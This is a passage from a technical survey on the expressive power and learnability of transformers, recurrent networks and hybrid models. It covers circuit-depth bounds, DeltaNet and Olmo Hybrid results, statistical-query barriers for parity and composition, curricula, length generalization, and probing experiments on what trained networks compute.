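If each $A_t$ is a permutation matrix, the state after n tokens holds the composition of n permutations. A single recurrent layer can therefore track five objects through any number of swaps, which a constant-depth transformer cannot do unless TC0 equals NC1. But a single layer can take many sequential stages, and the scan inside a recurrent layer takes about log n. Adding up n terms in an attention layer also takes about log n stages if each operation has two inputs.

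In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare architectures by the depth of the circuits with two-input gates needed to simulate them. For an input of n tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs depth O(log n), and a linear recurrent network needs O(log n · log* n). Here log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1, which is at most 5 for any input shorter than $2^{65536}$ tokens. Linear recurrent networks are therefore nearly as easy to run in parallel as transformers.

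How much they can compute depends on the matrices $A_t$. In Mamba and the older S4 these are so simple that both models stay within TC0, like transformers. DeltaNet uses $A = I-\beta kk^{\top}$, where k is a vector of length 1 and β a number that depends on the token. For k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix} \text{ if } \beta=2, \qquad \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \text{ if } \beta=1.$$

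The first matrix swaps two entries of the state. The second replaces both with their average, so their original order is lost. If β is restricted to values below 1, DeltaNet at fixed precision cannot even compute parity.

With the larger range, four layers of either DeltaNet or RWKV-7, both linear recurrent models, can multiply any number of 3 × 3 integer matrices and test whether an entry of the product is positive. This problem is among the hardest in PNC1, a class between NC1 and L that contains every problem linear recurrent networks can solve.

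Nonlinear recurrent networks can do even more. Suppose every vertex of a graph has at most one outgoing edge, and the edges arrive in order of their starting points, such as 1→3, 2→5, 3→4, 4→7. A network can follow the path from vertex 1 by storing only the current vertex, which changes from 1 to 3, then 4, then 7. One nonlinear layer with O(log n) bits of memory can do this because the edges on the path arrive in the order the path uses them.

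Deciding whether one vertex leads to another in such a graph is still among the hardest problems in L, and the best known circuits for those problems have depth about log² n. For a million tokens, log² n is about 400 and log n is about 20, so a nonlinear network would take about 20 times as long to run in parallel. Linear networks cannot solve this reachability problem unless L has much shallower circuits than anyone has found.

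Merrill and colleagues trained several architectures on inputs of size up to 100 and tested them on sizes up to 300. On the graph task, all did well at sizes seen in training, but only the nonlinear network stayed accurate on larger graphs. On matrix products, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network did well on longer inputs, while the transformer and Mamba did much worse. These results fit the theory, although a failure on longer inputs can also mean that training found weights that work only at the training lengths.

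### Mixing attention and recurrence

The k-hop bound applies to every recurrent network, linear or not. A recurrent network also needs at least n bits of memory in total to look up any one of n earlier bits, which two narrow attention layers can do. Hybrid models therefore alternate between recurrent and attention layers.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires both. The input is a list of bits, five pointers into the list and a series of swaps between pointers. The model has to output the bit that the first pointer points to after the swaps. Suppose the bits are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and the pointers are 3, 4, 6, 1 and 2. Swapping the first two pointers, then the second and third, then the first two again puts 6 in first place, and the sixth bit is 1. Code with variables that index into a list poses the same problem.

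A hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can track a sequence of swaps in its recurrent layers and then use attention to look up the resulting bit in a list, with a fixed number of layers and log n bits per number. A transformer of fixed depth cannot track the swaps unless TC0 equals NC1, and a recurrent network cannot store the list. Given polynomially many blank tokens, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1, including evaluating Boolean formulas. The attention layers turn the problem into a sequence of permutations of five objects, as in Barrington's theorem, and the recurrent layers compose them.

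Some tasks need attention layers even when a model also has recurrent layers, and researchers have begun to prove how many of each a task needs. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) uses a communication game for composing several functions in sequence. It models a full attention layer by letting a player receive a separate message from every later player, and a linear layer by letting the players pass only a single message down the line. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that a hybrid with one attention layer must grow at least as fast as √n to compose two functions. The known bound for one attention layer without recurrence is larger, n log n, but it is an open question whether √n is enough for a hybrid.

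### Olmo Hybrid's training results

Merrill, Li and colleagues also tested the idea on a full-sized language model by replacing three-quarters of the layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with a version of DeltaNet that can perform swaps. They trained the resulting model, Olmo Hybrid, on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. The replaced layers had used sliding-window attention, so the results do not compare recurrence with full attention in those layers.

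On RULER, a test of long inputs, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. Part of the gain comes from a different method of adapting the model to long inputs. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9.

In smaller experiments, the hybrid's average error on benchmarks was about 7 per cent lower than the transformer's at 60 million parameters, but only 2 per cent lower at a billion. From curves fitted to the training results, Merrill and colleagues nevertheless estimate that the hybrid's saving in tokens grows with size. To reach the same loss, a transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The projection for large models is uncertain. For a training budget of 10²² operations, they predict a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95 per cent interval for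 the difference includes zero.

It is less clear that the hybrid learns faster because it can express more. Merrill and colleagues derive this link from a model in which language consists of many separate tasks. But their model assumes that a network needs fewer examples to learn tasks it can express, which is most of what the model is meant to explain.

In their experiments, hybrids with Mamba-2 layers, which cannot track five objects unless TC0 equals NC1, did worse than hybrids with DeltaNet layers. But removing DeltaNet's ability to swap made almost no difference to language modelling. At a billion parameters, the average error on their benchmarks was 0.667 bits per byte without swaps and 0.669 with them, compared with 0.682 for the transformer. On the pointer task, the same change reduced the hybrid's accuracy from nearly perfect to 57 per cent after 128 swaps, where guessing would give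 50 per cent.

The hybrid's gains were also uneven. Its code score was lower than Olmo 3's after pretraining (17.1 against 19.6) and only slightly higher after the next stage (32.9 against 32.1), although running code is the theory's main example. After instruction training with the recipe designed for Olmo 3, it scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU but solved only 10 per cent of the 2025 AIME mathematics problems, half as many as Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training data did not suit the hybrid, and found its output sensitive to rounding errors that build up in the recurrent state.

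The table compares the architectures by task. Depth is the number of layers, and "none" means the result does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

| Task | Architecture | Depth needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, diameter up to D | Transformer, width $N^{\varepsilon}$ | O(log D) is enough | none |
| Connectivity, diameter up to D ≥ $N^{\varepsilon}$ | Transformer, width well below D | Ω(log D) | one-versus-two-cycles conjecture |
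| Connectivity of marked edges | Graph network, width m | about $N^{1/4}/\sqrt{m}$ or more | none |
| k-hop | Transformer, constant width | ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 is enough | none |
| k-hop | Fast attention, width a small power of n | O(log k) is enough | none |
| k-hop | Recurrent, kernel or sliding-window model, below the n/k⁶ size bounds | at least k | none |
| Permutations of five objects | Transformer, polynomial width | grows with n | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
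| Permutations of five objects | DeltaNet with swaps, or RWKV-7 | constant | none |
| Pointers, swaps and a list of n bits | Recurrent network with less than n bits of memory in total | impossible at any depth | none |
| Pointers, swaps and a list of n bits | Hybrid | constant | none |
| Paths through sorted edges | Nonlinear recurrent network | 1 | none |
| Paths through sorted edges | Linear recurrent network | more than constant | L has no circuits of depth O(log n · log* n) |

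## Why gradient training may miss a solution that exists

Wherever the table above gives a depth that is enough, someone chose the weights by hand. Whether a trained network will do the same computation depends on four questions:

1. Do suitable weights exist?
2. How many examples are enough to rule out unsuitable ones?
3. Does gradient descent reach suitable weights in a feasible number of steps?
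4. Do these weights also work on inputs longer than those in the training data?

Simulation theorems address only existence, and the sample bounds for C-RASP programs and positional transformers address only the number of examples.

The answers can differ widely even for a simple task. Suppose each input has 20 bits, and the label is the parity of a hidden subset of them. One layer can compute this by applying the averaging trick to the hidden positions. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible subsets. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so after 30 examples, about 0.001 wrong subsets remain on average. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination then finds the right subset quickly, but finding it by gradient descent is much harder.

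### Parity and statistical queries

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 matches the parity of bits 1 and 3 exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal. A network that has found all but one of the hidden positions therefore predicts no better than chance, and its loss is no lower than if it had found none of them.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on a bound that makes this precise. Write the label as h(x) = ±1 and the network's output as f(x), and let the loss be half the mean squared error. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

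$$\nabla L_h = \mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla f] - \mathbb{E}[h\,\nabla f].$$

Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. It measures how strongly ∇f correlates with the right parity. Since the parities are uncorrelated with each other, ∇f cannot correlate strongly with many of them at once. If F² is the mean squared length of ∇f, the squared correlations with all |H| parities add up to at most F². The gradient for one target therefore differs from the average over all targets by a mean square of at most

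$$\frac{F^2}{|H|}.$$

With 20 bits, the informative part of the gradient is typically at most about a thousandth of F. With 32 hidden positions among 64, there are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets, and the informative part is less than a billionth of F, which is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. An average over n examples also has a random error of about 1/√n, so the informative part would be distinguishable from this error only after about 10¹⁸ examples.

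The statistical-query (SQ) model generalises this argument. An SQ learner can request the average of any function of the examples, which it receives with an error of up to τ, but it never sees individual examples. A gradient is such an average. Gaussian elimination does not fit the model because it combines individual examples. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that parity remains hard for SQ learners even without errors in the labels, as long as the number of hidden positions and the number of irrelevant ones both grow with the input.

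The barrier does not apply to all gradient training. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that specially designed networks can learn parity in polynomial time with stochastic gradient descent, which processes examples a few at a time. Kim and Suzuki's theorem does not cover this method because it allows only gradients averaged over the whole training set, with worst-case errors of a limited size. With exponentially many examples, the theorem shows that a polynomial number of gradients leaves the error almost as high as always answering 0. The result is much weaker for polynomially many examples. With d¹² examples of d bits, it shows only that training takes more than about $d^{1/4}$ gradient evaluations, which is about three for 64 bits.

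### Composing hidden permutations

Parity does not need a deep network. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove a similar barrier for k-fold composition, a relative of the k-hop task that a transformer can solve by pointer doubling. The input consists of k permutations σ₁, …, σₖ of N objects and a starting object x. Between them come k hidden permutations π₁, …, πₖ, which are the same for every input and which the network has to learn:

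$$f(\sigma,x) = (\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x).$$

Wang and colleagues compare this to a question that mixes the text with background knowledge. A text states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out which day John plays, a reader also has to know that quarterback is a football position.

For every choice of hidden permutations, and every k that is a power of two, some transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers computes f exactly. Each layer has one attention head and no perceptron. The first layer computes one hop, which applies a hidden permutation and then the input permutation after it. Each later layer doubles the number of hops. For 16 hops on five objects, this construction uses five layers of width 560.

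A statistical query (SQ) learner that sees only k-hop examples needs either $N^{\Omega(k)}$ queries or answers with errors below $N^{-\Omega(k)}$. A number of examples proportional to $kN \log N$, on the order of a hundred for 16 hops on five objects, would be enough to identify the hidden permutations. In the same case, $N^k$ is 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion, although the theorem does not specify the constant in the exponent.

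A short calculation shows why long chains hide their parts. Suppose a learner's guess for the i-th hidden permutation is right for a fraction pᵢ of the objects. The random input permutations shuffle the objects after every hop, so all that matters is whether the guessed chain and the true chain are still at the same object. The chance that they give the same answer exceeds the chance level of 1/N by

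$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{Np_i-1}{N-1}.$$

A guessed permutation of five objects that is wrong by a single swap is right for three of them, so its factor is ½. After one hop, the learner answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. After 16 hops with one such mistake in each hidden permutation, it is right 20.001 per cent of the time. A nearly correct guess therefore scores much better than a random one on one-hop examples, but hardly any better on 16-hop examples.

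### A curriculum from easy to hard

Wang and colleagues show that training on easier examples removes the barrier. Their training has log₂ k + 1 stages, with examples of 1 hop, then 2, then 4, and so on up to k. Each stage takes one gradient step on the attention weights and one on the output layers.

The first gradient step already finds all the hidden permutations. Before training, each token attends equally to all the others. The token for object j in the i-th input permutation has the one-hop answer σᵢ(πᵢ(j)). This answer is always in the token for object πᵢ(j) in σᵢ, while its position in any other input permutation is random. Averaged over many examples, the gradient therefore singles out the right token, and one large step concentrates nearly all the attention on it. Each later layer learns in the same way to combine two chains from the previous layer.

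The theorem requires k to be a power of two, and the number of examples per stage M and the learning rate η to satisfy

$$M \ge \tilde\Omega(k^4N^6), \qquad \eta \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{k^2N^3}{\beta_0}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where β₀ is the initial scale of the output layers and ε a sufficiently small error. With high probability, the trained network's output probabilities are then within ε of the correct ones on every input. For 16 hops on five objects, M is about a billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling the number of hops multiplies this by 16, but it squares Nᵏ, which rises to about 2 × 10²².

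A second theorem gives the same guarantee when all the difficulties are mixed from the start. While a layer still attends to everything equally, its output contains no signal, so the layers above it receive almost no gradient. The layers therefore learn from the bottom up without a schedule.

In both theorems, each layer has its own output layer, and training compares its output with the correct answer for that layer's number of hops. The value matrices are fixed in advance so that each layer copies its result to the right place. These matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations, but gradient descent could not have learned them starting from zero, where their average gradient is zero. The theorems are the closest results so far to a proof that training can find the pointer-doubling solution, but much of the circuit is in place before training begins.

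### Tasks with nothing hidden

The SQ argument needs a large family of possible targets. The k-hop task and graph connectivity each have only one target, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a different measure of difficulty, the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that together reveal something about the label, given how often each token occurs in the input. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set S of positions with

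$$I\big(X[S],\hat P_X;\,Y\big) \ge n^{-O(1)},$$

where I is mutual information, X[S] the tokens at those positions, $\hat P_X$ the token counts and Y the label.

Distinguishing one cycle of 2n vertices from two cycles of n vertices each is also hard by this measure. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. Random graphs are easier because vertices with many edges are more likely to be connected. A network can therefore get many answers right by counting each vertex's edges, without following any path.

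Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove the "only if" direction for just one variant of the cycle task, with random initial weights and noisy or rounded gradients. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that the general claim is still a conjecture. Causal masks or well-chosen position codes might make some tasks with a high globality degree learnable.

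The proof covers a variant in which the graph is either one cycle of 3n vertices or three cycles of n. The vertices form n groups of three, and edges lead from each group to the next. The three edges between one group and the next therefore define a permutation of three objects, and the label depends on the composition of all n permutations. Gradient descent fails on this task even though a fixed number of layers is enough to compose permutations of three objects.

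### Examples that are too hard for the network

Training can also go wrong because the data contain examples that the network could not solve with any weights. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analyse a simplified transformer without softmax whose tokens each start with one row of the graph's adjacency matrix. Each layer can multiply three copies of what the previous layer computed, so the distance it covers triples. L layers solve connectivity for every graph of diameter up to $3^L$. If the weights are not negative, some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$ defeats them. (Each token is wider than the number of vertices, so the depth bounds for narrow transformers do not apply.)

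If the weights treat all vertices alike, each weight matrix is the sum of a local part and a global part. The local part follows paths by computing powers of the adjacency matrix. The global part ignores paths and predicts a connection between any two vertices that each have many edges.

Both parts grow at first, because most connected pairs are easy. After that, the global part raises the loss on disconnected graphs by predicting connections that do not exist, so these graphs make it shrink. Connected graphs with a diameter above $3^L$ make it grow, because the local part cannot reach from one end to the other and only the global part can lower the loss. If the shrinking effect is stronger, the global part falls to zero and the network computes connectivity by following paths. With two layers the limit is nine, so a chain of ten vertices, which has a diameter of nine, encourages path-following,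 while a chain of eleven encourages edge-counting.

The convergence theorem guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point, and it assumes that the weights stay symmetric and non-negative. Still, it gives a specific reason why harder data can make a network worse. This prediction depends on the exact threshold, because a bound of O(log D) layers would not determine which graphs to leave out.

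### Supervising the intermediate steps

Intermediate results can make a hard task learnable even without easier examples. The parity of four hidden bits a, b, c and d, written as ±1, is the product abcd. Kim and Suzuki add the products ab and cd to the training data, so that each step multiplies just two earlier values. With 64 input positions, there are 2,016 possible pairs but 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of 32.

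The one-layer transformer outputs one product at a time. At the start of training it attends equally to all earlier tokens, and a fixed perceptron φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(±1) = 1 turns the average of two bits into their product. The gradient then contains averages of three-way products, such as a · b · (ab). This product is 1 in every example for the right pair, but averages to nearly zero for other pairs. With slightly more than d² examples, a single gradient step is enough to learn any hidden subset of the d input bits whose size is a power of two.

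This result assumes that the network receives the correct earlier steps during training. If it has to use its own steps, early mistakes corrupt all the later ones. Kim and Suzuki solve this by blocking the later steps until the earlier ones give informative outputs on extra unlabelled inputs. Training then takes log₂ k gradient updates.

Someone who knows the hidden subset still has to provide the intermediate products. Extra tokens without this supervision do not seem to help. Abbe and colleagues extend their impossibility proof to networks that may write intermediate tokens but learn only from the final answer. With supervised steps, the globality degree of parity falls to 2, and that of the cycle task falls to 3 if the steps trace a path through the graph. However, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that training on the final answer alone can lead a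 transformer to step-by-step reasoning on a graph-traversal problem, given the right data.

More recent theorems cover training in which the network learns to stop writing out the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a transformer with log₂ k layers to compute the parity of k hidden bits. For 32 hidden bits, training has five stages, and the first shows the network all the products. Each later stage replaces one more level of the tree of pairs with blank tokens, so the network has to compute that level internally. After training on polynomially many examples, the network computes the parity in a single pass, with each layer computing one level of the tree.

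Gradient descent provably learns this parallel algorithm, but the training setup is tailored to it, with fixed perceptrons, integer weights and a mask that limits each position to lower levels of the tree. Parity also doesn't need the extra layers. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a two-layer transformer learns depth-first search in directed graphs from written traces and generalises to unseen graphs, provided the training data are symmetric under relabelling of the vertices. Ma and Sojoudi also construct deeper networks that look further ahead before each step, up to $1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges for k layers, or nine edges for six layers. The learning theorem covers only the two-layer network, so it remains open whether training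 would find the look-ahead.

### Learning instructions exactly

Kimon Fountoulakis's group at the University of Waterloo trains networks on an algorithm's individual instructions. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that feedforward networks can learn binary addition, multiplication and permutations without error. The networks also learn "subtract and branch if negative", a single instruction that is enough to write any program.

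Each training example is a rule for a few bits. One rule for addition maps 1 and 1 to 0 with a carry of 1. For two 10-bit numbers, 40 rules cover all 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible inputs. The network applies the rules to all the bits at once, rounds the result to zeros and ones, and repeats these steps up to 20 times as the carries move from bit to bit. Multiplying two 10-bit numbers takes 210 rules and 430 repetitions.

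The proof uses networks of infinite width, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The encoding makes all the rules orthogonal to each other. Rules that match the current input then get a positive weight w₁, and all other rules get a weight w₀ that is zero or slightly negative. For an output bit that should be 1, exactly one matching rule sets it, and the prediction is

$$w_1 + c\,w_0,$$

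where c is the number of non-matching rules that also set the bit. The prediction is positive if c is less than −w₁/w₀. For addition this ratio is at least 4, and c is at most 1. For a bit that should be 0, no matching rule contributes, so the prediction is never positive. (The printed theorem swaps the two cases, but the proof has them this way round.)

A single network also has random errors from its initial weights. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained networks makes these errors small enough for rounding to remove. The number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of bits.

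*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* extends the method to every algorithm in the LOCAL model, provided that no vertex has more than D neighbours and that messages and local memories have a bounded size. The network adds up the messages from a vertex's neighbours, so they could get mixed together, as they do in the MPC simulation. To prevent this, each vertex writes to a slot whose number no other vertex within two steps uses. Because each vertex has at most D neighbours, D² + 1 slots are enough, which is ten for D = 3. The number of training rules grows linearly with the size of the memory and messages, and quadratically with D.

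These guarantees are unusually strong because they cover every input of the permitted size and the result of gradient training. But gradient descent only has to store rules that already spell out the algorithm. Infinite width also removes much of what happens in ordinary training, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that networks in this regime cannot develop new internal features. The network has to be trained again to add 11-bit numbers, because they require a larger input.

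### Which constructions survive longer inputs

A network that is correct on all inputs of up to 100 tokens may do anything on inputs of 101. Theories of length generalization therefore have to assume that training is more likely to find some solutions than others. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs when a program in a small language called RASP-L solves the task at every length.

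*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) turned a similar idea into a theorem for C-RASP, the language of counting and comparing. If a C-RASP program computes a function, an idealised learning procedure generalises to inputs longer than those used in training. It produces a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, and in the limit they all carry out the same algorithm.

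Most of the constructions for parallel algorithms depend on the input length in some way:

| Construction | What has to change for longer inputs |
|---|---|
| Comparing two counts | nothing |
| Adding numbers by averaging | the factor n in the perceptron |
| Parallel scan | one more layer for each doubling of the length |
| Pointer doubling with fixed k | the spacing of the positions on the circle |
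| Message routing for MPC | the tokens' name vectors, the slot table and the width |

An attention head can check whether a text contains more a's than b's by averaging +1 for every a and −1 for every b, since only the sign of the result matters. This works at every length without position information. Looping removes the need for extra layers, and Merrill and Sabharwal's position vectors let one set of weights look up positions at every length. Weights that work at every length therefore exist for tasks beyond counting, but training on short inputs may find different weights.

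The guarantee covers different programs depending on how the network encodes positions. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), a program that uses no positional relations generalises even in transformers without position codes. A program that must refer to the previous position, such as one that checks whether a "b" comes directly after an "a", is covered only if the transformer uses absolute position codes, which give every position its own vector.

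Codes that represent only the distance between tokens have a different limitation. To copy a string of ten letters, a network has to look back ten positions for each letter, and to copy 20 letters it has to look back 20. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves that a single head cannot generalise to growing distances if its attention depends only on distance and has a unique maximum. If such a head learns to look back ten positions, it will do the same on longer strings.

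Written steps can have the same problem, because later steps are further from the input. Abbe and colleagues avoid it by hiding all but the latest state from the network and renumbering the positions, so the hundredth step looks just like the second. The choice of training examples can also help. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a transformer trained only on trees of depth 1 gets exponentially worse as trees get deeper. After further training on trees of depth 2, it can search trees of any depth.

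The C-RASP theory has been a good guide in practice. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that how well transformers generalise to longer inputs varies widely across tasks within TC0, in line with whether C-RASP with positional relations can express the task. But the theorem gives no bound on how long the training inputs must be, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP in general. The theory predicts success on some restricted versions of parity, though learning them may take an extremely large sample. The 2026 paper therefore derives a computable bound on the sample size, to distinguish tasks on which transformers generalise in a reasonable time from those on which they do so only in principle.

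## What trained networks have been found to compute

Proofs about training mostly cover simplified or partly hand-built networks, so researchers use experiments to study what ordinary training finds. They train standard transformers on a task with a known parallel algorithm, then check whether the networks' errors and internal activations fit that algorithm.

### Doubling in the k-hop task

With pointer doubling, one more layer should double the number of hops a transformer can follow. Sanford and colleagues tested this on random strings over a four-letter alphabet, with 100 tokens per input. The first token gave the number of hops, k, from 0 to 16, so a single network had to learn all 17 versions of the task. The networks had two to six layers and between 0.4 and 4.8 million parameters. In the main experiments, each network trained on 3.2 million fresh strings.

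| Layers | Most hops learned | Most hops at one per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 5 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the first layer only copies each token's predecessor, as in the construction. The results show that the deeper networks did not follow one hop per layer. A network did badly when the number of hops exceeded its limit. With four layers and 16 hops, it got 61 per cent of the tokens wrong, while guessing among four letters would get 75 per cent wrong.

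Sanford and colleagues also compared the attention weights with the pointers in the proof. In the construction, layers 2 to 6 attend 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops back. The heads they display from the trained six-layer network attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back. Combining a three-hop step with a four-hop pointer gives a seven-hop pointer, not the eight-hop one, so other heads in layer 5 probably contribute. The four-layer network matched the construction in every layer when it followed four hops. On 16 hops, it showed no clear pattern after layer 2.

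This is good evidence for something like pointer doubling, but the setup allows other methods. The smaller networks keep 128 numbers per token, more than the 100 tokens of the input, so one token could hold the whole string. Sanford and colleagues chose this width to make training easier. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, at roughly three times the number of parameters. The strings are also easy in one respect, because with four letters a hop goes back only three positions on average, and 16 hops usually stay within the last 50 tokens.

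The conditional lower bound also does not explain why the shallower networks failed. It applies only when width times heads is smaller than k, and here that product is at least 512. A four-layer network that follows eight hops may well exist.

Whether networks learned pointer doubling also depended on the amount of training data. Networks trained on 3,000 strings did nearly as well as those with unlimited data, but none trained on 1,000 strings learned to double. With 1,000 strings, the six-layer network handled three hops by following one hop in each of its last three layers, so a network deep enough for pointer doubling can still learn the sequential method.

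### Automata and their shortcuts

Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers to track the states of 19 automata over sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth got more than 99 per cent of the states right, though the typical run was often much worse. There are far too many possible inputs for the networks to have memorised them.

| Task | Layers | Best run (%) | Median run (%) |
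|---|---|---|---|
| Piece on a line of nine places | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 4 | 100 | 80.9 |
| Even permutations of four objects | 7 | 90.9 | 60.0 |
| Even permutations of five objects | 7 | 100 | 77.2 |
| All permutations of five objects | 7 | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| All permutations of five objects | 13 | 99.3 | 91.2 |

In theory, a transformer needs two layers to track a piece moving along a line of places, and two were enough in training. In a four-layer network trained on this task, some heads averaged over all the moves and others picked out the last time the piece was at an end of the line, as in the theoretical construction. A parallel scan can simulate any automaton on a sequence of 100 symbols in seven layers, but the trained networks needed 13 layers to exceed 99 per cent accuracy on the automaton whose states are all the permutations of five objects.

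A task's complexity class also does not predict the depth at which training succeeds. Composing even permutations has a constant-depth solution for four objects, but not for five unless TC0 equals NC1. Yet training needed ten layers to exceed 99 per cent accuracy for four objects and seven for five. Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels for five objects carry more information about the hidden computation, which would make the task easier to learn.

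These percentages measure accuracy on single states, but a simulation theorem requires every state to be correct. If errors were independent, a network with 99.9 per cent accuracy per state would make at least one error in about 10 per cent of 100-state sequences.

The networks failed on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained networks to compute parity on 40-bit strings in which ones and zeros were equally likely. Accuracy fell sharply when they made ones rarer or more common, probably because the network counts the ones and its perceptron memorises which counts are odd. If 90 per cent of the bits are ones, a string has 36 ones on average, but only about one training string in 11 million has that many. Consistent with this explanation, the errors were concentrated on counts that were rare in training.

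The transformer's accuracy also dropped on strings longer than 40 bits, partly because it had never seen the later position codes. Shifting all positions by a random amount during training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in all these tests. It also did better when the training data showed only some of the states, a restriction that made permutations of five objects much harder for the transformer to learn.

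Liu and colleagues solved this problem by giving up the shortcut. They had the transformer write down each state before reading the next symbol, and biased its attention towards recent tokens. It then kept perfect accuracy on changed distributions and on strings of up to 128 bits. Writing down the states without the attention bias did not help with longer strings, because the network could still count without using the states it had written. But this method takes one sequential step per symbol, so it loses the shortcut's speed.

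### Telling a scan from a heuristic

High accuracy does not show which algorithm a network uses. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside language models they had trained to compose up to 100 permutations of three or five objects. Most experiments used the 160-million-parameter model from the Pythia family.

Trained networks have been found to use two methods to compose a sequence of permutations. One resembles the parallel scan. The other first works out whether the final permutation is even or odd, which only requires counting the odd permutations in the input. In the earlier example r s r r, only s is odd, so the result is odd. That leaves three of the six permutations of three objects, and a scan-like computation then narrows them down to one.

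To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They ran a model on a sequence, then on the same sequence with a different first permutation. In the second run, they replaced the activations at the first t positions of one layer with those from the first run, and measured how far the answer moved back toward the original answer.

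If a six-layer model processes 64 symbols with a scan, its final token covers the last 32 symbols after five layers and gets the rest from position 32 in the sixth. Replacing the activations at positions 1 to 31 just before the sixth layer should therefore have no effect, while also replacing those at position 32 should restore the answer. A model that composed the permutations one by one would show a different pattern. In the trained models, the prefix that could be replaced without effect grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from a scan.

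In models that used parity, Li and colleagues saw the pattern of a scan when changing a permutation left the final parity the same. When the change altered the final parity, replacing a prefix after the early layers gave an answer with the wrong parity, because the final token already encoded the parity of the altered sequence.

Other measurements were consistent with this. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the state from the final token's activations. In the parity models, probes could read the parity from early layers, but the exact state only from much later ones. With three objects, the state probe gave the right answer a probability of about one third in those early layers, as expected if the model has determined only the parity. The parity models also had heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. For three objects, the strongest such head did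 so at 90 per cent of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the strongest head in a scan model.

Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods. GPT-2 models learned each method about equally often. Pythia models usually learned the scan if they had first trained on ordinary text, and the parity method if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity method, even for Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the scan.

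Scan models usually worked on longer sequences than parity models, but both failed abruptly not far beyond the training length of 100. A scan with this Pythia model's 12 layers could cover 4,096 symbols, so the number of layers did not cause the failure. The learned weights must depend on the training length in some other way.

Composing permutations of three objects has a constant-depth solution, but Li and colleagues found no sign of it in any model. They describe their tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for an algorithm. The tests are stronger evidence against step-by-step composition than for an exact scan.

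### Graph tasks

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues sorted graph problems into three classes according to which transformers can solve them.

| Class | Examples | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | number of edges, degree of a vertex | 1 | O(log N) |
| Parallelizable | connectivity, finding a cycle | O(log N) | $O(N^{\varepsilon})$, with blank tokens |
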